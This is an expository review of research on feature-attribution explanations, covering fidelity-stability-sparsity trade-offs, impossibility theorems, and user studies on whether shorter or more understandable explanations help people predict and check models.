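As the weight on stability approaches 1, both explanations approach the average of 0.30 and 0.30. If complexity instead gets a tenth of the weight of fidelity, and stability gets none, every non-zero attribution moves 0.05 closer to 0, and the first applicant's gradient becomes (0.55, 0, 0.15, 0). This removes the account from the explanation, but it also makes the attributions for the salary proof and the clean record too small.

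When the user knows in advance which inputs need explaining, standard optimisation software can solve the problem directly. When inputs arrive one at a time, POE treats the gradients at a sample of points as noisy measurements of a smoother explanation. It then estimates that explanation with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions.

Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with SmoothGrad and LIME on simple mathematical functions, mostly of three variables. On several functions, widening SmoothGrad's noise did not produce the trade of fidelity for stability that a user might expect. The formulas below show why, giving the change that averaging over noise of standard deviation δ makes to the gradient for a feature with value x.

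| Function of x | Gradient | Gradient after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3δ² |
| eˣ | eˣ | eˣ × e^(δ²/2) |
| sin x | cos x | cos x × e^(−δ²/2) |

For the cubic function, averaging adds the same amount to every explanation. The explanations move away from the gradient but stay just as far from one another, so fidelity falls and stability does not improve. For the exponential function, averaging increases the differences between explanations, by 65% at δ = 1, so both fidelity and stability get worse. Averaging shrinks the differences only for the sine function, where it produces the expected trade-off of lower fidelity for greater stability.

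The stability measure in these experiments gives every pair of inputs equal weight, however far apart they are, which is stricter than comparing only neighbours. This doesn't affect the result for the cubic and exponential functions, because the formulas hold at any distance.

LIME was just as hard to tune, because changing the width of its neighbourhood could also worsen both properties on some functions, including the exponential. However, the linear formula that Tadesse and colleagues print for LIME has no constant term, so the result may not fully apply to the usual version.

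POE reached the best available combinations throughout, as expected, because it directly minimises the losses used to judge every method. The comparison supports the claim that SmoothGrad's and LIME's settings are unreliable controls more strongly than the claim that POE's explanations are more useful.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, keep the existing methods and search for the best weighted average of their explanations. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For any metric based on squared error, they prove that:

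error of the average = average error of the explanations − how much their predictions differ

The average is therefore never worse than the typical explanation that went into it. Explanations A and B both have an infidelity of 0.060 when an evaluator removes two features at a time. Their average, (0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.05), has an infidelity of 0.030, and no other weighting of the two does better.

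That improvement has drawbacks. The mixture is less sparse than either A or B, with an entropy of 1.29. It also gives each proof 0.15, but losing one proof leaves the applicant's score unchanged, and losing both lowers it by 0.60, not 0.30. The mixture scores well because its errors are never very large, even though it does not describe the bank's rule.

Decker and colleagues tested their approach on 500 photographs. They chose the weights using 50 alterations of each image and measured the results on 200 new alterations. For one network, ResNet-18, they combined seven gradient-based methods, with these results. The last column is the change in the network's output after ROAD removes the 10% of pixels that the explanation ranks highest.

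| Weights chosen for | Average sensitivity (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.471 | 2.82 | −2.66 |
| Both | 0.427 | 2.83 | −3.30 |
| Stability | 0.410 | 2.97 | −3.36 |

The trade-off between sensitivity and infidelity is mild. Choosing weights for both properties achieves most of the gain in stability with almost no increase in infidelity. On ROAD, which also measures fidelity, the weights chosen for stability did best. The same stable explanations can therefore score worse on one fidelity metric and better on another.

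The ROAD result needs some caution. Guided backpropagation was the most stable single method, so the stable mixture probably relies on it heavily. Yet guided backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's upper layers. Decker and colleagues themselves warn that a weakness shared by all the methods can survive averaging.

In the same study, no single set of weights worked for every image. The best weights varied widely, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. In a mix of six versions of LIME, images with small objects needed sparser versions than images with large objects. A user who fixes the number of features in advance may therefore include too many for some inputs and too few for others.

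### What the impossibility results rule out

Some conflicts remain however a method combines its objectives. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the features don't interact, each one gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

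Users often want to know how a small change in a feature would affect the model's prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for rich enough classes of models, no rule for answering that question from a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing in the worst case.

An example with a single graded feature shows why. Suppose one bank's score rises steadily by 0.60 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, while a second bank's score rises by 0.60 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls at a rate of 0.60 per unit. At 0.9, both scores are 0.54 above the baseline, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.54 in both cases. But a small increase in the feature would raise the applicant's score at the first bank and lower it at the second. The gradient captures this difference, since it is 0.60 at the first bank and −0.60 at the second.

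The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that interest the user. The yes-or-no version of the loan model does not meet this condition, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof works for features with more than a few distinct values. The second assumption is that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine almost any behaviour near the input with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size are usually flexible enough.

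A worst-case result doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on eight tabular and image datasets, and report that complete and linear methods can fail there too. People do interpret attributions in ways the theorem shows can be wrong. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trials study that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's overall survival result.

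Despite the theorem, Shapley values are correct about what they calculate, and the 0.54 accurately describes how the feature raised the score above the baseline. The theorem also allows reliable answers for linear models, and for very small changes, where the gradient works. Anyone who can run the model can also change the feature and look at the new output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this, and found that once the user has defined the question, repeated runs can outperform many complex attribution methods.

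Explanations that advise people on how to get a different decision cannot always be stable. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) describe this limit in *Attribution-based explanations that provide recourse cannot be robust*. The loan switch is a simple example, because the document worth improving is different on each side of the switch, so the advice has to change there too.

Han and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem in 2022. Decker and colleagues summarise it as showing that no single attribution method can faithfully approximate the behaviour of every model. The loan model shows how such a limit can arise. A formula with a constant and one number per feature cannot match the either/or rule for all 16 combinations of features. The best such formula starts at 0.25 and adds the Shapley values, and it is wrong by 0.15 on every combination. The theorem does not rule out a method that is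 accurate within a stated neighbourhood, as B is when only one feature is missing, or the use of different methods on different models. Nor does it rule out explanations with a richer form. A formula that adds 0.60 for each proof and subtracts 0.60 when the applicant has both matches the loan model on all 16 combinations, with only one more term for the reader to understand.

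## Do people predict and check a model better with sparser explanations?

Sparsity metrics are based on the assumption that smaller explanations are, as Dembinsky and colleagues write, "generally easier to understand". Researchers can test this assumption by giving people a task and measuring how quickly and accurately they do it.

An explanation of the loan score can be used for tasks that make different demands on people. They might have to predict another applicant's score, which is called forward simulation, or answer a what-if question, such as whether losing the salary proof would lower the score. They might also have to check whether the bank used a forbidden feature, or notice that a score is badly wrong. They then have to decide how far to rely on the score.

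Most of the experiments varied the model or how much of it people could see, or used rules that the researchers wrote by hand, rather than varying a post-hoc explanation. Their results apply only partly to post-hoc explanations, because these can have low fidelity in a way that a model's own formula cannot.

### Two features or eight

The largest set of experiments comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. The researchers varied whether the regression used two features or eight, and whether people could see its coefficients (a "clear" model) or not (a "black box"). The two-feature model was:

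price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

All participants saw all eight features of every apartment. For the ten ordinary apartments in the main test, both models gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups with a model and another 250 with no model. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict. The table shows the average size of their errors, calculated from the reported test statistics. Values are in standard deviations of participants' average errors, and 0 is the mean of the four groups.

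| | Two features | Eight features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear model | −0.66 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| Black box | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Using fewer features helped a lot when people could see the coefficients, but only a little when they could not. People who saw eight coefficients did slightly worse than people who saw none. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

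People also seem to have learned the short formula. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants shown the clear two-feature model estimated prices close to its predictions before seeing them.

This is good evidence that people can predict the output of a short formula better than that of a long one, but the formula they saw was the whole model. A two-feature explanation of an eight-feature model would leave out six features, and readers' predictions would be less accurate whenever those features affected the output.

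### Following the model and catching its mistakes

Participants then saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. For ordinary apartments, copying the prediction would have been more accurate, on average, than adjusting it. If a short, visible formula leads people to rely on a model when they should, participants with the clear two-feature model ought to have stayed closer to its predictions.

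Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared this group with the group that had the eight-feature black box and found no significant difference in any of the three experiments that tested it (p = 0.50, 0.63 and 0.38). They designed the first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. The number of features also had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.14 in the first experiment).

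The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used another measure of reliance:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. This measure distinguishes moving towards the model from already agreeing with it. The two groups again did not differ significantly on it (p = 0.21).

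People's reported views of the model were a poor guide to how they used it. In the first experiment, participants with the clear two-feature model reported 0.25 points more confidence in its predictions on a five-point scale, but they deviated from those predictions just as much.

The researchers also included an apartment that the model greatly overpriced. The formula gives $1,516,000 for its one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, because it adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = 0.003 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second). The number of features had a weaker and less certain effect (p = 0.29 and p = 0.045).

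In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the clear model was no longer at a disadvantage. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout, and that people had anchored on the high price they had just predicted the model would give.

The fourth experiment tested the first idea. Its 800 participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. Half saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the clear model still corrected it about 0.35 standard deviations less. With the warning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

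Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read this as a sign of information overload. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the fourth experiment used only two-feature models, and a formula with two coefficients and a constant is about as sparse as a useful explanation can be. If even that formula distracts people, shortening explanations further will hardly help. Before the first experiment, the researchers had also suggested that people may accept a prediction more readily when they can see how the model reached it. A warning could counteract that tendency too, so the fourth experiment does not settle which explanation is right.

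All four experiments used one kind of model and one subject area, and all the participants were members of the public. The researchers also note that the eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which may have confused people or looked like an error. Some of the difficulty people had simulating that model may therefore have come from this weight rather than from the number of features.

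### Which additions slow people down

A longer explanation can have more lines, longer lines or more ideas to keep in mind. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured these separately. They wrote sets of if-then rules about either the food an imaginary alien would like or the medicine that would suit it. Participants saw a case, the rules and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Because the aliens were imaginary, participants couldn't use prior knowledge to find the answer.

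Each of the six experiments recruited 100 people. The analysis covers 452 of the 600, mainly because the researchers excluded those who failed the practice questions. The table shows how each change affected the time, in seconds, that people needed to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| One more item in a rule's conclusion | +1.3 | +1.7 |
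| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| Definitions written out in place, with no separate name | −15.3 | −11.8 |

The effect of longer conclusions was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, and neither was the effect of repetition in the medicine experiment.

The last row surprised the researchers, who had expected that naming a new concept once would save time compared with spelling it out wherever it was needed. These results suggest that defining "proof of means" as a new term would shorten the loan rule but make it slower to read. A separate definition adds a line, which is part of the reason, but the effect looks larger than an extra line can explain. A concept that people already know, or that the rules use many times, might still save time.

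Narayanan and colleagues conclude that their changes had little effect on accuracy, but their figures suggest a larger effect. They describe the accuracy results as logistic regression weights, but weights of that size could not be as statistically significant as reported with only about 700 to 1,100 answers per experiment. The numbers fit if they are changes in the proportion of correct answers. On that reading, each extra line lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in the food experiment and 1.7 in the medicine experiment, so going from two lines to ten would lower it by about 9 and 14 points.

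New concepts seem to have had the opposite effect. Each one raised accuracy by 2.2 points in the food experiment and 4.3 in the medicine one, even though it slowed people down. For both length and concepts, only the medicine result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people think more slowly and carefully, while others cause errors. Combining lines and concepts into a single "complexity" metric would hide this difference.

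Lage and colleagues extended the work to forward simulation and what-if questions in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). New concepts again slowed people most, followed by length, while repetition had little effect. Forward simulation was the fastest task. What-if questions were the slowest and least accurate, probably because people first worked out what the rules implied for the original case before considering the change.

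Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* that this follow-up involved 900 people in six studies and found no significant link between complexity and accuracy. Participants had unlimited time, however, and Lage and colleagues expect that a time limit would make the slower answers wrong.

### Counting the steps a person has to carry out

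Counting features doesn't measure how much a reader has to do with each one. Slack and colleagues instead counted operations, which are the comparisons and arithmetic steps a program performs when it runs the model on one input. In one of their examples, an input that reaches its answer five levels down a decision tree takes 17 operations, and one that goes down ten levels takes 32.

They asked 1,000 people to work through three models by hand and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition question and said they had tried to answer correctly. The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three units in its hidden layer. Participants first calculated the model's yes-or-no answer for one input, then said what the answer would be after a small change to that input. For the second question, they could see their earlier working but had no blanks for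 a new calculation. Someone guessing would have a 50% chance of getting each question right and a 25% chance of getting both right.

| Model | First answer correct | What-if answer correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did not do significantly better than guessing on what-if questions about the neural network. Some took more than 30 minutes to simulate it, which few people would do outside a paid study.

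The paper concludes that people take longer and become less accurate as the number of operations rises. The increase in time is clear across all the models, but the detailed results show a clear drop in accuracy only within decision trees. Every neural network needed more operations than every logistic regression, so the experiment cannot show whether people struggled with the number of operations or with the kind of model.

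The logistic regression is the closest of the three to a feature attribution, since the reader multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results. Its inputs ranged from two features to five, and accuracy showed no clear trend. Slack and colleagues say the range may have been too narrow to show one, and some participants may not have understood the task. Their experiment therefore gives little reason to expect cutting a loan explanation from four features to two to make readers more accurate.

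### Choosing the better of two models

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, varied the number of features shown more finely than the other studies here. They recruited 796 people through Mechanical Turk and showed them pairs of models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. For each pair, participants saw bar charts of the most important features and chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings. Each person judged ten pairs, with 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 features in the charts.

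One model in each pair was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. Both were tested on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. Different groups saw SHAP attributions for a black-box model, the coefficients of a ridge or lasso linear regression, or random numbers as a placebo, so only the SHAP group saw a real post-hoc explanation.

The number of features had no detectable effect. The logistic regression estimate was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. Dinu and colleagues do not state the unit. If it is the effect of one extra feature, the interval still allows large effects. If people were 50% correct with one feature, they could be anywhere from 37% to 75% correct with 19. The statistical model also let the effect differ between types of explanation and datasets, so the estimate may apply to only one combination of explanation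 type and dataset.

The task was also too hard to reveal much. The table shows how often people chose correctly and how much the two models they chose between differed in test accuracy. The larger dataset added eight features, such as room type, to the original 19.

| Explanation | Correct, 19 features | Difference between models | Correct, larger dataset | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
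| Random | 49.5% | – | 60.2% | – |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 0.01 | 46.7% | 0.14 |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 0.01 | 54.3% | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 0.20 | 69.5% | 0.36 |

On the smaller dataset, the "better" linear model was better by only about 0.01, so people could hardly have recognised it from any chart. The difference between the models was larger on the larger dataset, which may partly explain SHAP's success there. Random explanations also did surprisingly well on that dataset. The screen showed each model's error on the listing, and Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error. That rule gives the right answer in six of the ten pairs in the larger dataset and five of ten in the smaller one.

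The result is weak evidence that the length of the feature list doesn't matter, because when most answers are close to chance, a longer or shorter list can make little difference to accuracy. It does show that people can judge models badly even with a very short list.

### Explanations built to be faithful, stable or sparse

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) constructed feature attributions with chosen properties. They did this because LIME and SHAP differ in so many ways that an experiment comparing them cannot show which difference helped the reader. One kind of attribution was as faithful as possible. The others were sparse, stable, or both, and as faithful as those constraints allowed. For one input in their example, the faithful explanation has four non-zero attributions and the sparse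 one has two.

They first ran the experiment on simulated users, which were small decision trees trained on ten examples. They used the results to predict 17 differences between explanations, then tested those predictions on people. Participants studied ten examples with the correct answers, then answered 30 questions. Their task was to diagnose aliens with the help of an "alien researcher", whose advice was the explanation.

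The researchers recruited 287 people and analysed the responses of the 156 who passed the comprehension checks. With four tasks and four kinds of explanation, this left a median of ten people per group.

| Task | Predicted best | Significant results for all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Spot a forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three |
| Answer a what-if question | Stable | Stable beat sparse |
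| Predict the output | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat sparse-and-stable |
| Predict the output under time pressure | Sparse | None |

Faithful explanations were clearly best for spotting a forbidden feature. Participants learned to check whether the feature's attribution was exactly 0, and a sparse explanation can assign 0 to a feature that the model uses slightly. Explanation B of the loan score has the same fault, but worse. If the law forbade the bank to consider savings, a reader of B would see a 0 next to the proof of savings and might wrongly conclude that the model was legal.

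Stable explanations helped people answer some what-if questions, but the content of the explanations may not be the reason. In that task, the function had a steady overall trend with small ripples on top. The stable explanation described the trend, while the faithful one followed the ripples. Yet several people with stable explanations ignored them and worked out the trend from the examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that people can easily set aside an explanation that never changes, which leaves them more attention for the cases.

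The text and the results table seem to conflict on how sparse explanations performed under time pressure. In the text, faithful explanations did significantly worse than sparse ones (p < 0.01), but the table shows no significant difference between any two kinds of explanation when all participants are included. The result in the text appears to come from a second analysis of only the better-scoring half of each group.

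In that second analysis, 13 of the 17 predicted differences held for the better half of participants, compared with 7 for all participants. Nofshin and colleagues justify the split by saying that participants seemed to fall into two clusters, those who had worked out how to use the explanation and those who were guessing. This is plausible, but the researchers chose the better half using the scores they were trying to explain. Dropping the low scorers from every group removes much of the ordinary variation, so the remaining differences look more certain than they are. It also leaves only about five people per group.

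The choice of questions also favoured the researchers' predictions. They included cases that the simulated user got right with the expected best explanation and wrong with the others, although they added other cases as a safeguard. They also chose functions that would force a trade-off between the properties. These choices are sensible for testing whether an effect can occur, but they make the sizes of the differences a poor guide to ordinary use.

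Nofshin and colleagues propose that time pressure explains why earlier studies disagree about whether short explanations help people predict a model. The evidence is thin, since it comes from the better-performing half of a few small groups. The proposal also doesn't fit the apartment experiments, where people simulated the two-feature formula much better even though there was no time limit. The amount of arithmetic may explain the disagreement better, because adding eight terms with large coefficients is harder than adding four small ones.

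The mixed results are also a reason to be cautious about replacing people with simulations. *CoAX* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 virtual participants per condition and between one and nine attributes in the explanation. Simulations can show which comparisons are worth making, but in Nofshin and colleagues' study more than half of the differences found in simulation were not statistically significant when all the real participants were included.

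### Simulation, error detection and reliance

The evidence that sparser explanations help is strongest for forward simulation. People predicted the apartment model's output much better from two visible coefficients than from eight, but this result is limited to cases where those coefficients were the whole model. The evidence for smaller reductions is weaker. Going from five features to two in the logistic regressions did not clearly improve accuracy, and neither did the sparse attributions in the alien experiment. The experiments therefore do not identify a number of features above which readers begin to fail.

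More items can also help if each one carries useful information, which a limit on the number of items doesn't take into account. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measured how well explanations helped to predict a language model's answers to questions about a text. Each explanation consisted of the one, two or three parts of the text with the highest attributions. When the parts were whole sentences, adding more of them improved the predictions. When they were smaller units, such as single tokens, the explanations still helped, but adding more units apparently didn't improve the predictions further.

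Most of these experiments also showed the explanation during the test, so they measured how well people could apply it rather than what they had learned about the model. To measure learning, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has participants study heatmaps over time-series plots and then predict the classification of new plots that have no heatmaps. It varies how correct the heatmaps are, but the same design would also work for studying explanation length.

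Detecting errors is a different skill, because the reader often has to notice something missing from the model. The apartment model had no term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so no list of its features, long or short, could have pointed to the problem. A warning about the unusual case helped, and having people make their own estimate first may also have helped. Neither requires a change to the explanation. If the task is to check whether the model used a forbidden feature, shortening the explanation can do harm because it may omit that feature.

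The apartment experiments provide no evidence that a short, visible formula makes people follow good predictions more closely. In a 2015 study of systems that support doctors' decisions, cited by Narayanan and colleagues, Bussone and colleagues found that very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance. Short or absent explanations avoided the over-reliance but lowered trust. Shortening an explanation might therefore make people generally more sceptical of a model without making them better at telling its good predictions from its bad ones. None of the experiments described here tested this directly by varying the length of a post-hoc explanation and recording how often people followed the model when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong.

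## Do people prefer shorter explanations, and what else makes one hard to follow?

A person can find an explanation convincing and still be unable to use it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) define one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. A model that always predicts the most common outcome is easy to apply, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

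The experiments on predicting and checking a model measured how well people did those tasks. Preference studies ask people which explanation they believe, like or feel they understand, and the answers are only indirect evidence of what they understood. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers*, a summary of a review of 107 user studies, describes the link between explanations, people's perceptions and real-world outcomes as still unclear.

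### Longer rules can seem more believable

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the common assumption that people prefer short rules. They showed crowd workers pairs of rules learned from data by algorithms, one short and one long, and asked which was more plausible. In most pairs, the two rules covered about the same number of cases and were about equally accurate, but the movie pairs differed more. Under one short rule, for example, a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The longer alternative requires broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print.

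The five experiments collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people. The first, which tested only length, collected 1,002 of those judgments. In the table, a positive correlation means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation with length | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
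| Movie ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | < 0.001 |

People preferred longer rules on two subjects and did not prefer shorter rules on any. The p-values probably overstate the certainty of these results, because their calculation assumes that every judgment is independent, and many workers judged several pairs. The mushroom result comes from only ten pairs, so something other than length could have made those long rules more convincing.

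Fürnkranz and colleagues relate the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student with a deep concern for social justice, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of people chose it. The extra detail fits what they were told about Linda, which makes the option feel more likely.

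The comparison with rules is imperfect because the extra detail about Linda is part of the claim, whereas an extra condition in a rule limits the cases the claim covers. "Applicants with a salary proof and a clean record repay their loans" can be right more often than "applicants with a salary proof repay their loans". So preferring the longer rule may be reasonable, especially for workers who did not know how accurate either rule was.

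The word "and" may also have misled people. "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means he invited both groups, not only the people who belong to both. In a second experiment, workers also had to answer test questions in which one rule combined conditions that could not both be true. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (a correlation of −0.03) and weakened for mushrooms (0.28). But the share of workers who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The workers who remained may have been more careful in general, so a better grasp of "and" may not explain the whole change.

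A third experiment showed workers how many films each movie rule covered and how often it was right. Workers now favoured the more accurate rule (the correlation rose from 0.00 to 0.24), but the number of films had no detectable effect. In one pair, the short rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the longer one for 29 of 55 (53%), a difference that means very little with only 55 films. Since longer rules often fit a smaller set of cases more closely, showing accuracy figures may lead readers to prefer them.

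Earlier studies that Fürnkranz and colleagues review give mixed results. In 1993, Kononenko found that doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred a display of weights for all the attributes, which is close to a feature attribution. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson had 100 students compare models. For data about labour, which the researchers expected them to know something about, the students found larger models easier to understand, but they preferred smaller models for data about contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggested that prior knowledge makes the extra detail easier to follow. This explanation does not fit the mushroom result well, since few crowd workers are likely to know much about mushrooms.

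Narayanan and colleagues found that people liked longer explanations less. Their participants rated each set of rules about imaginary aliens from 1 to 10. Every extra line lowered the rating by 0.17 points in the food experiment and 0.19 in the medicine experiment, so ten lines would score 1.3 to 1.5 points lower than two.

The two studies' results may differ because people had different tasks. The workers judging plausibility could see an extra condition as another reason to believe the conclusion, and they did not have to apply it. An extra line gave people checking a recommendation more text to search before they could answer.

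People's ratings were also a poor guide to how accurately they answered. New concepts seem to have made answers more accurate in both of Narayanan and colleagues' experiments. Yet each new concept lowered the rating by 0.21 points in the food experiment and had no clear effect on the rating in the medicine experiment.

### One changed feature or several

Most designers of counterfactual explanations try to change as few features as possible. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) reviewed 100 methods and found that researchers had tested only 21% of them on users. Few papers specify a number of changes, and the numbers they give range from one or two to between 8 and 30.

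According to Keane and colleagues, a group at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests. People rated counterfactuals with two or three changed features much higher than those with one. One of the group's studies, *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence* (Förster, Klier and colleagues, 2020), asked 164 people to evaluate explanations from several methods and found that concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive. Methods can differ in all these qualities as well as in length, so the ratings do not show that people liked the extra changes themselves.

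Longer counterfactuals could sometimes be more coherent. "If you were ten years older, you would get the loan" describes someone who has aged ten years without gaining any work experience. Changing both age and work experience describes a more believable person. Förster, Hühn and colleagues treat coherence as essential in *Capturing Users' Reality* and designed a method to produce coherent counterfactuals.

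A higher rating does not make a counterfactual better advice. A loan applicant who has proof of neither salary nor savings can be approved by adding only proof of salary. A counterfactual that also added proof of savings might seem more thorough, but an applicant who followed it would have to find a document that the bank does not need.

There is still little evidence on this question. Röber, Festor and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* that user experiments comparing subtypes of post-hoc explanation are largely nonexistent.

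Some evidence suggests that leaving things out also harms understanding. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2013 study of a recommendation system in which Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness of explanations (whether they contained nothing but the truth) and their completeness (whether they contained the whole truth). Completeness was important for helping people understand the system accurately. Explanation B of the loan score is sound in this sense if the reader knows that it removes one feature at a time, but it is far from complete. The 2013 study was qualitative and covered one kind of system, so designers cannot use it to determine how many features to include.

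### What the seven-item limit measures

Keane and colleagues object that the case for sparse explanations often rests on intuition and loose references to working memory. The usual reference is a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who argued that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. The standard test measures how many unrelated digits, letters or words people can repeat in order after hearing them read out.

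What counts as one item depends on what the person knows. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are nine items to someone who remembers each letter separately but three to someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that limited this kind of grouping and estimated that people can hold about four items in short-term memory. A loan officer might group the salary proof and the savings proof as one item, "proof of means", while a first-time applicant treats them as two.

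An explanation on a screen also stays visible while the person uses it, so someone adding up explanation A's attributions (0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05) has to remember only the running total. The same would be true of a list of 14 attributions, although adding them would take longer and leave more room for mistakes.

How features relate to each other may matter more for memory than how many there are. Two interchangeable features, such as the salary proof and the savings proof, might be harder to think about than six whose effects add up, because a reader has to consider both to work out what happens without one. This seems plausible but needs an experiment that compares the two cases directly.

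Existing experiments do not show a limit at seven either. Narayanan and colleagues fitted a linear trend to results for explanations of two, six and ten lines, which cannot reveal a sudden limit between those lengths. Memory span is more relevant when a bank employee reads the reasons out over the phone, or when an applicant has to remember them later.

### Whether readers understand the features

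A short list of features is little help to someone who does not know what the features mean. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) describe a Feature Understandability Scale, which measures how well people think they understand each feature. People answer eight questions about a numerical feature, or nine about a categorical one, on a five-point scale. The questions cover how the feature is measured and how it relates to the outcome. A feature's score is its average rating.

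That first study judged the resulting explanations only at face value. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on people. The researchers used one dataset about customers leaving a telecoms company and another about the physical signs of smoking, and collected about 30 ratings of how understandable each feature was. They then trained two models on each dataset. One used the five most informative features, and the other used the five that people understood best among the eight or nine most informative. For smoking, the second method replaced two blood measurements, Gtp and serum creatinine, with age and weight.

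The explanations for both models took the same form, a short text based on SHAP values. One group of 60 people saw explanations in pairs and chose the one they understood better. Another group of 59 rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50.

| | Telecoms customers | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Average understandability, informative features | 3.96 | 3.54 |
| Average understandability, understandable features | 4.16 | 3.79 |
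| Balanced accuracy, informative features | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Balanced accuracy, understandable features | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| Choices in favour of understandable features | 185 of 300 | 200 of 300 |
| Advantage in separate ratings | 1.03 points (p = 0.17) | 0.08 points (p = 0.85) |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on each class.)

People chose the explanations with understandable features significantly more often than chance. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimate the probability of that choice at 64.5% for the telecoms data and 71.5% for smoking. The separate ratings barely differed, which is compatible with this result. When people have to pick one explanation, a slight preference can show up, and their choices show how often they prefer an explanation rather than by how much.

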